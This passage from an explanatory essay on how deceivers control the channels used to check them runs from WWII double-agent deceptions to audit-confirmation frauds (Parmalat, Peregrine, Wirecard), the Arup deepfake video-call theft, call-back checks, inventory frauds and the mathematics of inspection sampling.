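| Mullet | An insurance company | The government wanted its records on the Calais area |
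| Bronx | A slightly drunk officer | A landing in the Bay of Biscay in mid-June |

The agents' reports all came from one deception plan, which limited how much their agreement could show, however many of them agreed. Apart from Bronx, whose report was meant to keep a tank division near Bordeaux, the agents all pointed towards Calais. An analyst who believed these sources were real could treat their reports as nearly independent, because a railway clerk and an insurance company have little reason to make the same mistake.

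In 1943 the Twenty Committee considered inventing seven to ten divisions, but it believed the agents would need support from radio traffic like that of real divisions. The army could not spare enough operators until the winter. Once it could, German listeners had what looked like separate evidence for the agents' reports. The cut set for this deception therefore contained at least two points, the agents and the radio traffic.

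The Germans also interrogated Allied soldiers captured in Normandy, a channel the British could not easily control. The prisoners belonged to units that the agents had already reported, so the Germans became more willing to believe the agents about the troops still in England. Interrogation was a sound way to check which units had reached France, but the British had told the truth about those units, and prisoners taken in Normandy could not show whether an army was waiting in Kent.

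Early on 6 June, the day of the landings, Garbo tried to send a warning that troops were about to leave for France. The German operator was not listening, so the warning arrived too late to help the Germans, who gave Garbo extra credit for sending it. On 9 June he sent a long report and asked for it to be passed urgently to the German High Command. He claimed that there had been 75 divisions in Britain on the day of the landings (the real number was about 50) and argued that Normandy was a diversion. Two days later Berlin wrote that his reports of the past week had been confirmed "without exception".

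### What the Germans did because of it

The Germans believed in the invented army. A captured German map dated 15 May 1944 showed the false positions, and a booklet for field commanders included coloured drawings of imaginary divisions' badges. Accounts differ widely on how much this belief changed German decisions.

Masterman wrote that about seven attacking divisions expected in Normandy stayed near Calais for a fortnight. He also mentioned, with some doubt, newspaper reports that the German general Alfred Jodl put the number at fifteen. MI5 claims that the deception kept 21 divisions there throughout July and August. These figures partly measure different things, because 19 of MI5's 21 were infantry divisions, some of which might have stayed to guard the coast anyway.

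The Germans had other reasons to keep troops near Calais. Hitler had always thought it was the most likely landing place, and Jodl said that the divisions were also protecting launch sites for the new V-weapons. Immediately after Garbo's message of 9 June, one armoured division moved to the Somme and another to Ghent, both towards Calais. The timing suggests that the message influenced the orders, but commanders who already expected a second landing might have given them without it.

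The official history says that the divisions held back "really might have tipped the balance" in Normandy. This judgement of their value in battle does not establish how much of the delay the agents caused. The CIA's *Review Bodyguard of Lies* claims more modestly that double agents contributed importantly to the deception. Masterman thought nobody could compare the agents with the other channels until historians had studied the German evidence. The safest conclusion is that the agents strengthened a belief the Germans already held and helped it survive the landings. The evidence does not support a precise figure for how many divisions they delayed.

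### Why a good record could not show that an agent was free

German officers relied on Garbo because so much of what he told them had proved true. Such a record can distinguish a competent spy from an incompetent one, but a controlled spy can have the same record as a free one if his controller is willing to tell the truth just as often.

Suppose a German officer thought there was a one in ten chance that an agent was under British control. Suppose also that a free agent would get 90% of his checkable reports right, and that MI5 let the agents it controlled be right just as often. Either kind of agent would then be equally likely to send an accurate report, so each one would have a likelihood ratio of 1, and even a hundred of them would leave his estimate at one in ten.

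An unusually good record might even be a sign of control. If controlled agents were right 95% of the time because their controllers knew all the facts, a hundred correct reports out of a hundred would favour control by about 220 to 1, and the officer should put the chance of control at about 96%. MI5 largely avoided exposing its agents in this way by making them gather information as real spies would, with the same limits on what they could learn.

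The officer would have done better to ask which true reports the British would not have let a controlled agent send. Timely news that made the British lose a battle would have been strong evidence that the agent was free. A letter about a convoy was very weak evidence if the letter arrived after the landings, because the British lost almost nothing by sending it. This test has limits, since a real spy's letters can also be late, and the British sometimes made real sacrifices. In February 1944 they sent an agent called Tricycle to Lisbon with information so good that they expected it to confirm his high standing.

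False reports did not expose the agents either. MI5 several times used agents to help fake a threat to invade Norway, and expected to lose them. When no invasion came, the Germans usually decided that the plan had changed or that the British had fooled an honest spy. Both explanations were reasonable, so an agent could send a false report and still be trusted.

The Abwehr's organisation made matters worse because its officers recruited and ran their own agents, and their prestige, and probably their income, depended on how good those agents seemed. The officer best placed to notice that something was wrong with an agent was therefore usually the agent's most determined defender. MI5 once had an agent make crass mistakes on purpose. It wanted the Germans to realise he was under British control and form a false idea of how the British ran such agents, but the Germans went on trusting him.

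A German officer in Lisbon, code-named Artist, posed a more dangerous test when he secretly began to help the British. He told them enough to catch Garbo if Garbo had been a real spy. If Artist had defected openly, the Germans would have expected the British to arrest the agents he knew about, and would have concluded that any who kept transmitting were under British control. Because this test depended on how the British acted on Artist's information, a controlled agent could not have passed it by sending accurate reports.

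The British therefore left Artist in Lisbon. In May 1944 the Germans tricked him into leaving Portugal and took him to Germany, where they could question him. MI5 shut down Tricycle's case and waited. The landings took place before the Germans had worked out what Artist knew, and Masterman admits that the system narrowly survived.

### Flying bombs that fell short

In June 1944 the Germans began firing V-1s, small pilotless aircraft loaded with explosive, at London from northern France. They asked their agents where the bombs were landing so that they could correct the range. The bombs tended to fall two or three miles short of Trafalgar Square, in the south and east. The agents, whom MI5 controlled, were to exaggerate the number that landed in the north and west and say as little as possible about the others. The Germans would then think they were overshooting and shorten the range still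 further.

The controlled agents could also report a bomb's correct location with the wrong time. *Missiles* (Brader, 1991) summarises the account of R. V. Jones, a wartime head of scientific intelligence, who said the British paired the location of one V-1 with the impact time of another. Masterman says that times mattered mainly for the later V-2 rockets, because the Germans could calculate when each rocket would arrive. In both versions the report described real damage, so checking the building would not have exposed the deception.

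This time the Germans had a separate source. They had fitted some V-1s with radio transmitters, and their direction-finding stations used the signals to estimate where each of these bombs came down. In his memoir, *Most Secret War*, Jones describes a map the Allies found when they overran the headquarters of the regiment firing the bombs. On it, the impacts located from the transmitters were mainly south of London, which was correct, while those reported by the agents were in the centre.

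According to a report in the regiment's files, its officers noticed the conflict and decided that the agents were particularly reliable and the direction-finding must be wrong. They thus trusted the agents' years of accurate reports over the direction-finding, the only one of the two channels that the British did not control. This was not foolish on their assumptions, since the equipment could have had a consistent error and they thought they knew the agents well. But they were wrong to treat the agents' record as evidence against British control. They could have tested the equipment by tracking a bomb fired at a known point on German-held ground. If the equipment had passed, they would have had good reason to doubt the agents.

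Aerial photographs from before and after a few days of attacks could have settled the question by showing where the new damage was, whatever the agents claimed. But according to Brader's summary, the British kept German reconnaissance aircraft away from London from mid-1941 to mid-1944. When the Germans did get pictures, cloud hid part of the city, and they could not tell which damage was recent because they had nothing to compare the pictures with. Because the British had blocked this channel for three years, they did not need to falsify it.

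Two other channels worried MI5. Evening newspapers printed maps showing where bombs had fallen in various London boroughs. In Lisbon, a German agent known as Ostro was selling reports from invented sub-agents in England. He was outside British control, and his reports were almost entirely false. They still influenced the Germans' estimate of where their bombs were landing, so the British plotted them on a map and adjusted their own agents' reports so that the combined average fell where they wanted. An independent channel gave the Germans little protection as long as the British could read it and adjust for it.

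The effect of the deception on the V-1s is hard to measure. Ministers did not want responsibility for diverting bombs from one part of London to another, and they approved the policy only in mid-August, a few weeks before the main attack from France ended. Over the whole campaign the average point of impact was within 3.5 kilometres of the centre of the County of London, so any shift was modest. A scientific expert later estimated that many thousands more people would have died if the average impact had been five miles further west, but he knew nothing about the deception and attributed the bombs' falling short to German miscalculation.

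The evidence that the deception worked is better for the V-2 rockets. The agents reported real explosions in central London but gave them the times of rockets that had fallen five to eight miles short. In the four weeks to 17 February 1945, the average point of impact moved east by about two miles a week and ended well outside the London region. The deception would have produced this shift, but no one can know whether it would have happened anyway.

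### Captured radios in the Netherlands

German officers used the same method against Britain in an operation they called Englandspiel (the England Game). The Special Operations Executive (SOE), Britain's wartime sabotage organisation, was parachuting agents into the occupied Netherlands. In March 1942 the Germans captured one of its radio operators, Huub Lauwers, and made him transmit under their control.

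SOE operators put agreed mistakes into their messages as a security check, so that a captured operator could warn London by leaving them out. Lauwers did this, and London noticed but put the omission down to carelessness, since free operators sometimes forgot their checks too.

If a free operator forgot his check in one message out of five and a captured one omitted it in nine out of ten, a single omission would have a likelihood ratio of 4.5 in favour of capture. SOE could reasonably have carried on after one such message while it looked for other evidence. Repeated omissions by an operator who normally remembered would have been close to conclusive. Instead, SOE arranged further parachute drops through the captured radio. German soldiers were waiting for the new agents, whose radios then seemed to confirm that all was well. The Germans caught more than 50 agents this way and executed most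 of them.

In August 1943 two of the prisoners escaped to Switzerland, where they told the British what had happened. Their account was the independent check that SOE needed. But the Germans had used a captured radio to tell London that the two men were now working for the Gestapo, and when they reached England the British locked them up.

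## Bank confirmations and video calls supplied by the deceiver

London judged its agents in the Netherlands by messages from radios that the Germans held. An auditor who checks a company's cash against the company's own ledgers and bank statements is in much the same position, because the people who might have taken the money also keep the papers. Auditors therefore ask the bank. An external confirmation is a written reply that the auditor obtains directly from an outsider, such as a bank or a customer, about a figure in the client's accounts. (Stock counts and site visits do a similar job for goods.)

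The bank's reply is independent of the ledger only if the client cannot influence the reply. When money is missing, somebody at the client usually knows and has a strong reason to forge a reply. Suppose a client who handled the letters would supply a false confirmation in eight out of ten such cases. A clean reply then has a likelihood ratio of at most 1.25 in favor of the money being there, however official the letterhead looks. If the auditor controls the letters, and a dishonest client intercepts them only one time in 200, the ratio can approach 200.

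### Where a client can step in

Auditors of companies listed in the United States follow *AS 2310* (2023), a standard issued by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. It covers each step of a confirmation, and every step gives a dishonest client a chance to deceive the auditor.

| Step | How a client can take control | What the auditor must do under the standard |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the account | Steer the auditor away from the false account | Select the items, considering how the company manages its cash |
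| Finding the address | Supply an address the client controls | Determine that the request is properly addressed |
| Sending | Offer to post the letter | Send it directly to the bank |
| Receiving | Forge a reply, or alter a real one | Obtain the reply directly from the bank |
| Following up | Explain the silence and offer other papers | Contact the bank again, then use other procedures |

A positive confirmation request asks the bank to reply in every case, while a negative request asks it to reply only if it disagrees. The auditor treats silence as agreement, so anyone who destroys a negative request produces a false confirmation. The PCAOB does not accept negative requests as sufficient evidence on their own.

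A blank confirmation form leaves the balance for the bank to fill in. This prevents a clerk from approving a figure without looking it up, although fewer recipients reply. It does little to stop a forger at the client, who already knows what the ledger shows and can enter the matching figure.

### Parmalat's account at Bank of America

At the end of 2002 the Italian dairy group Parmalat claimed to have €3.95 billion (about $4.9 billion) in cash and securities at Bank of America in New York. The account, supposedly held by its Cayman Islands subsidiary Bonlat, did not exist. According to *Parmalat Finanziaria S.p.A*, a summary of charges brought by the US markets regulator, the SEC, Bonlat's auditors certified its 2002 financial statements using a forged confirmation. Storelli's *Corporate Governance Failures* reports testimony by Parmalat's former finance chief, Fausto Tonna, that the forgers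 picked the bank at random and created the account with a scanner, a computer and a printer.

Parmalat's managers could influence which auditor examined the false account. Italian law required the group to change its main auditor after nine years, so Deloitte replaced Grant Thornton in 1999. But Grant Thornton kept auditing Bonlat and most of the other offshore companies, and Deloitte relied heavily on its work when certifying the whole group's accounts. Deloitte's assurance about the Bank of America account came from Grant Thornton, though an investor who saw the names of two large audit firms might have thought that both had checked the cash.

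*Financial Scandals and the Role of Private Enforcement* (Ferrarini and Giudici, 2005) recounts an allegation that two Grant Thornton partners knew of the frauds and suggested creating Bonlat because they feared that Deloitte would discover them. The partners denied involvement. If the allegation was true, the false confirmation had to deceive only the people who relied on the auditors in charge, not those auditors themselves.

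Accounts of how the confirmations were sent and received are incomplete. The Independent's *'Immense chasm of debts' at Parmalat travel firm* reported an allegation that Grant Thornton had failed at least eight times to send confirmation requests when auditing Parmalat's subsidiaries. Grant Thornton did obtain a document, dated 6 March 2003, that appeared to confirm Bonlat's holdings, but it was forged, and the forger only had to get it into the audit file.

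Grant Thornton followed up in December 2003, after Parmalat had failed to pay a bond on time. Consob, the Italian markets regulator, told the auditors to investigate the account, and they wrote directly to Bank of America. Their inquiry exposed a forgery that had supported the accounts for nine months. The bank replied that it had no account relationship with Bonlat and that the March document was false, according to Accountancy Age's *Auditor caught up in Parmalat black hole*. *Will Parmalat become the Enron of Europe?* reported that Parmalat dated the reply to 17 December, though Storelli describes a three-line fax from the bank on 9 December.

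Evidence outside the forgers' control had been available for at least a year. Parmalat kept borrowing at high rates while claiming to have billions in cash. On 5 December 2002 an analyst at the bank Merrill Lynch calculated that the company was paying more interest on its debt than it earned on its cash, and advised investors to sell. Parmalat's managers could forge a bank letter, but they could not hide the borrowing, because the money had to come from real lenders. Most other analysts accepted the company's strategy, and one firm defended it as a way of saving tax. The tax explanation let them dismiss contrary evidence, just as the theory of a temporary wall at Djerf al-Naddaf had let Curveball's readers dismiss it.

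Storelli lists about eleven sources of control that Parmalat's managers had to deceive, including the directors, lenders, rating agencies, financial press and regulators, and finds it too hard to believe that they did so without outside help. But deceiving them all is easier when many of them read the same audited accounts. Storelli himself describes a chain in which rating agencies trust the auditors, banks trust the ratings and investors trust the banks, so each group endorses the claim that the cash exists without asking Bank of America.

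### The post-office box in Cedar Falls

Russell Wasendorf, the founder of Peregrine Financial Group, a futures broker in Cedar Falls, Iowa, stole customers' money for nearly 20 years. He described his method in detail in a signed confession that he left when he attempted suicide on 9 July 2012.

Wasendorf arranged to be the only person at the firm who saw the real statements from US Bank. Within hours of receiving one, he made a counterfeit for his accounting department. When auditors and regulators began posting confirmation forms to the bank, he rented a post-office box and printed its address on the counterfeit statements as the bank's. The forms then came to him. He typed in the balance he needed, forged a bank officer's signature and posted them back.

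The auditors chose a real account at a real bank, and they mailed the letters and received the replies themselves. Wasendorf needed to control only the address. The firm's outside accountant and the National Futures Association, the industry's self-regulator, could both ask about the account, but if they took the address from a counterfeit statement, both letters went to him. The cut set for this deception, meaning the channels he had to control, was the post-office box and the flow of statements, however many people wrote to the bank.

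AS 2310 now lists signs that someone may have intercepted a confirmation, such as a reply that comes from a different address, lacks a signature or omits the original request. Wasendorf's replies would have shown none of these signs, because he replied from the address on the form, signed it and returned the original. The signs can help an auditor catch a careless forger, but they don't reveal that the auditor had the wrong address from the start.

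In 2012 the National Futures Association began using an electronic confirmation service. The service reached the bank through its own list of verified contacts instead of the address on Peregrine's statements. Wasendorf had to authorise the bank to answer, and he could not refuse for long without arousing suspicion. The regulator learned that a Peregrine account held about $5 million, not the roughly $225 million the firm had reported. Customers had lost more than $200 million, and in 2013 a federal judge sentenced Wasendorf to 50 years in prison.

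The electronic service exposed the fraud because it obtained the bank's address separately. If it had asked Peregrine for the bank's e-mail address, Wasendorf could have supplied a false one as easily as he had rented the post office box. A confirmation is independent only if the contact details come from neither the party being checked nor any document that party could have altered.

### Wirecard's trustees

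The German payments company Wirecard put trustees between its auditors and the banks. It claimed to earn much of its profit through partner companies in Asia and the Middle East, and said trustees held the resulting cash in escrow accounts. The trustee in Singapore supposedly kept the money at OCBC, a large local bank. The *Financial Times* reported in 2020 that EY, Wirecard's auditor, had gone more than three years without asking OCBC directly about the accounts, and had relied on documents from the trustee and Wirecard. Singapore prosecutors later charged the trustee's director with falsifying letters about the balances.

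At the end of 2019 Wirecard had a new trustee, a lawyer in Manila, and the money had supposedly moved to two Philippine banks, BDO and BPI. The sum was €1.9 billion, about a quarter of the company's balance sheet. By then Wirecard had hired another audit firm, KPMG, to investigate press reports of fraud. In April 2020 KPMG reported publicly that it could not verify the escrow balances for earlier years.

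In June EY checked with the head offices of BDO and BPI, and both banks called the documents spurious. Wirecard announced on 18 June that its auditor could not confirm the €1.9 billion, and filed for insolvency a week later. The governor of the Philippine central bank said none of the money had entered the country's financial system.

The papers from two unrelated banks, which had appeared to support each other, had all come through the trustee. Even if an auditor had sent a letter to the trustee's correct address herself and received a genuine reply, she would have learned nothing about the banks. The trustee had become the confirming party, and Wirecard had chosen him. The PCAOB now tells auditors to consider what they know about a confirming party's motives and objectivity before selecting one.

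Of the Philippine banks, BDO said that one of its officers had falsified a certificate, and BPI suspended an employee whose signature appeared on a document. A letter to a branch officer named by the client might therefore have reached a real banker and still brought back a false answer. To get a false answer from the bank's central confirmations department, the client would have needed either a corrupt employee there or false entries in the bank's records, both of which are harder to arrange.

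### What the standards now require

The current AS 2310 applies to audits of financial years ending on or after 15 June 2025. It replaced a version under which auditors often lost control of the confirmation process. The PCAOB's explanation in the Federal Register (2023) cites repeated inspection findings and enforcement cases. Inspectors found, for example, that some auditors did not consider verifying where electronic replies came from.

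Besides the duties in the table above, if the bank has sent its answer to the client, the auditor must ask the bank to send it again, directly to the auditor. The auditor must treat an oral answer as no answer. For cash held by third parties, the auditor must either obtain a confirmation or look directly at information that a knowledgeable outsider maintains.

The standard's examples include viewing an account on the bank's secure website. This can be stronger evidence than a letter, but only if the auditor controls how she reaches the site. If she watches the client's bookkeeper open a page on the client's computer, she is still relying on a channel the client controls. Wasendorf confessed that he had also learned to falsify online statements, and that regulators accepted them.

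Electronic confirmation services raise a similar problem of control. In 2022 the PCAOB observed that some banks would answer only through a particular service. The Trusted Professional reported its warning that auditors must establish whether they can rely on that service's controls. AS 2310 requires auditors to check that those controls work and that the client cannot override them through ownership, a contract or another business tie. The service protects the auditor from a false address on a bank statement, but confirmations from many banks may pass through one company, and an intruder there could falsify all of them.

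The current version of the international standard, ISA 505, applies to audits of periods beginning on or after 15 December 2009. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) began the revision in December 2005, two years after Parmalat collapsed. On its project page, *External Confirmations*, the IAASB acknowledged that confirmations "may not always be as reliable as expected". ISA 505 requires auditors to control the requests, address them properly and have replies sent directly to them. Unlike the US standard, it does not itself require auditors to confirm cash, but a companion standard requires them to consider whether they should.

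National regulators have tightened their versions of ISA 505. The UK's Financial Reporting Council (FRC) revised *ISA (UK) 505* (2025) for periods beginning on or after 15 December 2024, and updated it in October 2025. The FRC explained that digital confirmations had become common since the previous revision. Ireland's regulator, IAASA, applied its own revision to the same periods and banned negative confirmations.

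Regulators have so far addressed AI mainly through general rules about evidence. The FRC's June 2025 guidance on AI in audits focuses on the tools auditors use. A PCAOB amendment that applies to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025 is more relevant to forgery, though it was not written only for AI. When a client provides electronic information that it says came from an outside source, the auditor must find out how the client obtained it and test either the information or the controls meant to prevent the client from altering it. The IAASB's revised fraud standard, issued in 2025 for periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026, still requires auditors to investigate documents that may not be authentic.

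This emphasis on origin is sensible. An AI system can produce invoices, contracts and bank letters that match one another and avoid slips like those in the Niger papers, so consistency becomes weaker evidence that documents are genuine. But it cannot make a bank's staff confirm an account that is not in the bank's records unless it can also compromise the bank or intercept the reply.

### The video call at Arup

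In January 2024 a finance employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message about a secret transaction that seemed to come from the firm's chief financial officer in Britain. The employee suspected fraud. The sender then arranged a video call, where the employee recognised the chief financial officer and several colleagues and stopped doubting the message.

The employee made 15 transfers totaling HK$200 million (about US$25 million) to five bank accounts in Hong Kong, and discovered the deception only after contacting head office. Hong Kong police announced the case in February without naming the company, and Arup confirmed in May that it was the victim. According to the police, every other participant in the call was fake. The fraudsters had used public recordings of real staff to make the images and voices. Most of the meeting was prerecorded, and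 the employee had little to do beyond an introduction.

The employee sensibly looked for more evidence after the first message, but the sender of that message supplied it. The invitation, the faces and the voices were all part of a meeting the fraudsters had set up, so the call was one channel no matter how many people appeared on it. The fraudsters could add another colleague to the screen without gaining control of another person, telephone or office.

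Extra faces carry a little information, because each gives the forger another chance to make a visible mistake. Suppose a fabricated face has a visible flaw one time in ten, and that these flaws are independent. All six faces will then look convincing in about 53% of fraudulent calls. Even if a genuine call always looks convincing, the likelihood ratio in favor of a genuine call is only about 1.9. In practice it would be lower, since one program probably made all six faces and would tend to make them equally well or badly.

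Before such software existed, a meeting with six familiar colleagues was strong evidence that the instruction was genuine, because a fraudster would have needed six actors who looked and sounded like them or six corrupt employees. People therefore had good reason to trust video calls, and they kept trusting them after the calls became easier to fake.

Hong Kong police suggested asking participants to move their heads or answer questions, which would expose a recording. But a fraudster who knows about this test can use software that changes his face and voice while he speaks, and can research likely questions. The better check is to leave the call and contact one of the participants another way.

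### Calling back

In a call-back, the recipient of a request rings the supposed sender on a number recorded before the request arrived. Ringing the number in the message does not count, since a fraudster will have supplied his own. An incoming call that appears to come from the chief financial officer's number is also weak evidence, because criminals can falsify the number a telephone displays. At Arup, the employee could have hung up and rung the officer's known extension in Britain.

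The FBI gave similar advice in May 2025, when it warned that criminals were impersonating senior US officials in text messages and AI-generated voice messages. It told recipients to independently find a phone number for the person and call it. This advice does not require recipients to recognize an artificial voice.

A case in Singapore two months earlier closely resembled Arup's. Fraudsters posing as a multinational's chief financial officer invited its finance director to a video call with fabricated executives. As in the Hong Kong case, the victim believed the people on the call were real, and the director transferred about US$499,000. The director became suspicious when the fraudsters asked for a further US$1.4 million, and police in Singapore and Hong Kong recovered the first payment.

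Call-backs fail if the recorded number is wrong. An intruder who can edit a company's staff directory or supplier list may replace a number weeks before requesting payment. The employee then follows the call-back rule and rings the fraudster, much as auditors wrote to Wasendorf's post-office box. Companies can reduce this risk by keeping a dated copy of important numbers where directory administrators cannot change it. When somebody reports a new number, an employee should confirm the change by ringing the old one.

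A call to the correct number can also reach a criminal. In a SIM swap, he persuades a mobile network to move the victim's number to a SIM card in his own phone. He may instead switch on call forwarding or break into an office phone system. British fraudsters used a simpler trick on landlines. They told people to hang up and ring their bank, but stayed on the line and played a dialling tone, so victims who dialled the bank's real number were still talking to the fraudster. Telephone companies have since shortened how long a caller can hold a line open.

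A second call-back helps only if the fraudster would have to defeat it separately. If all the numbers come from one directory and there is a 2% chance that he has edited it, the likelihood ratio cannot exceed 50, however many colleagues the employee rings. The same limit applied to the water director's three reports. Taking one number from the directory and the other from an old printed list would remove much of that shared risk.

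The colleague who answers must also know first-hand whether the instruction is genuine. A real finance manager may have received the same false message and may repeat it in good faith, in which case his confirmation relies on the fraudster's message too. The employee should ask whether he issued the instruction himself and, if he did not, call the person who supposedly did.

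## What physical inspection of goods adds and how it is fooled

A call to the right person can show whether he gave an instruction, but someone has to visit a warehouse to check that it contains the goods listed in a company's books. Until the late 1930s, American auditors often skipped this inspection and relied on the client's own stock records.

### The drugs that McKesson did not have

McKesson & Robbins was a large American drug company run by F. Donald Coster, an impostor whose real name was Philip Musica. After the fraud came out in December 1938, Time reported that about a quarter of the company's $86.6 million in assets existed only on the books. The false assets were fictitious inventory and money that no customer owed, according to Interne Revision digital's *McKesson & Robbins (1938)*.

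The false stock belonged to a crude drug department, which supposedly bought from five Canadian suppliers and left the goods with them until they were sold. The auditors, Price Waterhouse, testified that these suppliers had confirmed the stock in letters mailed directly to the auditors' offices. Auditors now also require bank confirmations to be sent to them directly, but direct delivery did not help here because the supposed suppliers were part of the fraud.

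Coster kept the department's records in excellent order. Time's *Price, Water-house Pays* recounts that when the truth came out, a Price Waterhouse man called it "the best-run department in the business". In a real warehouse, bottles break and clerks miscount, so the books never quite match the shelves. Records of invented stock show no such discrepancies unless the forger adds them.

An auditor who had asked to see the drugs would have found none. In 1939 the American Institute of Accountants made observing the stock count a normal part of an audit wherever this was practicable and reasonable. Its *Statements on Auditing Procedure* explained that an auditor could watch how the client's staff counted, ask questions and have items recounted in front of him. The whisky company Schenley went further. *Time* reported that its directors decided accountants could not know much about whisky and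 hired engineers to inspect $44 million of stock.

The directors had a point. An accountant can count barrels, but he needs some way of telling what is in them.

### Seawater in the oil tanks

Tino De Angelis, a commodities dealer, stored vegetable oil in 139 leased tanks in Bayonne, New Jersey, and borrowed against it. An American Express subsidiary inspected the tanks and issued warehouse receipts certifying how much oil they held, and lenders accepted the receipts as security. Foerster (2024), who tells the story in a book on investing, quotes one lender as saying, "We didn't deal with this Tino character. We dealt with American Express."

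American Express sent inspectors, but often one of De Angelis's men climbed the tank, lowered a weighted tape and shouted down that it was 90% full, according to Time's *The Man Who Fooled Everybody*. The inspector on the ground was still relying on De Angelis's word for what was in the tank. Some tanks were full of water with a thin layer of oil on top, and many were empty. At weekends the men pumped oil from tank to tank through connecting pipes, so the same oil could pass inspection several times.

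In June 1960 a caller who claimed to work the night shift told the subsidiary how the measuring was rigged. A metal chamber filled with soybean oil sat under the hatch where inspectors lowered their tape, and the rest of the tank held water. The subsidiary ordered a surprise inspection. As Foerster describes it, the inspectors found every opening welded shut except the measuring hatch, and found water in all five tanks they managed to check. They came back after the weekend to check the others and saw nothing suspicious. A later report attributed the water to broken steam pipes, and business went on as before.

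If one tank in ten had a leak and the leaks were unrelated, the chance of finding water in all five would be one in 100,000. The real chance was higher, because one broken pipe might have flooded several neighbouring tanks. Even so, the result was a strong reason to drain the rest. The subsidiary had a reason not to drain them, since all its profits in the late 1950s had come from two companies that De Angelis owned.

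A tape measures only the height of the liquid, but a pressure gauge at the bottom of the tank can help distinguish oil from water. A cubic metre of soybean oil weighs about 920 kilograms and a cubic metre of seawater about 1,025, so with ten metres of liquid in the tank, the gauge would read about 11% higher for seawater. A cheat who knew about the gauge could have lowered the water to nine metres and left the oil in the chamber at ten, making the tape and gauge readings consistent with a tank full of oil. An inspector who drew liquid from the bottom of the tank and kept drawing would have been harder to deceive, because water sinks below oil and any small compartment of real oil hidden behind the tap would soon have run dry. Three years after the tip, somebody opened the tap on one tank, and seawater ran out for 12 days.

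The lenders could also have caught De Angelis from their offices by comparing their receipts, but they were competitors and never did. At one time he had loans on three times as much oil as the tanks could hold, and by the end the receipts covered twice as much vegetable oil as existed in the United States.

### Stones and steel sold as nickel

In March 2023 the London Metal Exchange (LME) cancelled nine warrants for 54 tonnes of nickel belonging to the bank JPMorgan Chase. A warrant gives its holder title to a particular lot of metal in an exchange-approved warehouse, and traders had long treated it as proof that the metal was there. The exchange had heard that what was delivered as nickel from a Rotterdam warehouse was actually stones, according to *LME rocked by new nickel scandal after finding bags of stones*.

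*The return of the London Metal Exchange's nickel curse* (Home, 2023) notes that the exchange's rules required the warehouse company, Access World, to weigh all metal before putting it on warrant and to audit its stock every year, and that stones should not have passed either inspection. Fastmarkets' *Access World and the non-nickel stones* reported that the false lot went on warrant at the start of 2022, so it escaped notice for about a year. Most other metals sit in open stacks, but this nickel was stored as briquettes in bags, which warehouses typically weighed only once, on arrival. That weighing could not have revealed any later swap of the contents.

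The exchange explained in *Invalidation of Nine Nickel Warrants and Asian Hours Nickel Trading Postponement* (2023) that weight helped reveal the stones when the company checked. Solid nickel is about three times as dense as most stone, so a bag of stones that looks the right size is far too light. To match both size and weight, a forger has to buy something nearly as dense as nickel.

Steel is nearly as dense as nickel and much cheaper. Companies linked to the businessman Prateek Gupta sold the commodity trader Trafigura 107 cargoes, described as nickel of at least 99.8% purity, for about $500 million. *Trafigura v Gupta* (Saini, 2026), a High Court judgment in London, records that the bills of lading (the carrier's receipts, which also give title to the goods) and the insurance certificates all described the cargoes as nickel. The arrangement worked much like a loan. Trafigura bought the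 metal at sea and Gupta's companies were to buy it back at the end of the voyage, so the containers could stay closed. Citibank relied on the same bills of lading when it financed the trades. Neither Trafigura nor Citibank had opened a container, though an outsider might have thought that each had checked the metal.

The contracts also called for certificates of analysis, which give a metal's composition. By September 2022 Trafigura's staff had found that these were missing for about 75% of the cargo the company had paid for. The certificates it did receive appeared to come from the manufacturer and showed pure nickel, even for a cargo that turned out to be stainless steel sheets, so the missing ones would have been little help. As Saini pointed out, nobody could match a certificate to a cargo without opening the container.

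In October 2022 Citibank insisted on inspections. Gupta's side took almost two weeks to agree which containers Trafigura could inspect, then offered two cargoes on condition that a firm it chose inspected them. Indian authorities had already penalised that firm for false certificates. When Trafigura insisted on its own inspectors, Gupta's side objected to moving the same two cargoes, and Saini concluded that it had planned to obtain a false report. A favourable report might have been enough to put off further inspections, because one of Trafigura's traders had told Gupta that they could wait once inspectors had seen nickel.

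On 9 November Trafigura's inspectors opened containers in Rotterdam and found what appeared to be carbon steel. Eight more containers inspected in December held carbon steel, although Gupta's companies had by then sent a spreadsheet listing their contents as nickel alloys. Trafigura eventually sold nearly all the metal from its 91 remaining cargoes for just under $10 million, about 2% of what it had paid.

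Gupta argued that two Trafigura traders had proposed the scheme and knew about the cargoes. Saini rejected this and held Gupta liable. NDTV's *Indian Businessman Refused Permission To Appeal In Trafigura Nickel Fraud Suit* reported that Gupta was refused permission to appeal. In separate criminal proceedings, a Dubai court convicted him of forgery in 2024, but he was acquitted on appeal, according to GTR's *Gupta was convicted, then acquitted, in Dubai over Trafigura fraud*.

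### How many items to open

An inspector can rarely open everything. If a fraction $f$ of the items is false and she picks one at random, the chance that it is genuine is $1-f$. The chance that $n$ random items are all genuine is about $(1-f)^n$, so she finds at least one false item with probability

$$1-(1-f)^n.$$

| Share of items that is false | Items needed for a 90% chance of finding one | Items needed for a 95% chance |
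|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 5 |
| 10% | 22 | 29 |
| 5% | 45 | 59 |
| 1% | 230 | 299 |

The formula is approximate because an inspector does not put items back after checking them, which makes fraud slightly easier to find. The size of the warehouse hardly matters as long as the sample is a small part of it. A small sample is therefore enough to find a large fraud. None of the 91 cargoes that Trafigura held was the nickel it had paid for, so opening one properly chosen container would have revealed a problem. Trafigura had reason to open one as early as September 2020, when its finance staff questioned why the seller accepted voyages of up to six months and paid about five percentage points over the benchmark interest rate to finance them.

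Small frauds are much harder to find by sampling. The nine false LME warrants were 0.14% of the 6,337 then in force, and an inspector would have had to check about 1,800 of them to have a 95% chance of finding one. The exchange instead asked its warehouses to inspect every bag of nickel on warrant. The warehouses found no more stones, and the exchange's own inspectors found none in their sample tests, according to *Completion of Nickel Warrant Checks and Confirmation of Asian Hours Nickel Trading* (2023).

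These figures assume that the inspector recognises every false item she examines. If she recognises one only with probability $d$, her chance of success falls to $1-(1-fd)^n$. If a tenth of the items are false and her test misses half of those, she needs to examine 59 items instead of 29 for a 95% chance. At Bayonne, $d$ was close to zero because the tape measure gave the same reading for oil, water and a small chamber of oil inside a tank of water. Even if American Express had measured all 139 tanks this way every day, it would have learned almost nothing about what they held.

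The figures also assume that the deceiver cannot influence the sample. If a client has 100 containers, ten of them false, and offers the inspector 29 of the other 90, her chance of finding a false one is zero instead of about 95%. Let $s$ be the chance that the deceiver can steer the sample, or learn it early enough to put real goods in the right places. The chance that a false stock passes is then

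$$s+(1-s)(1-f)^n,$$

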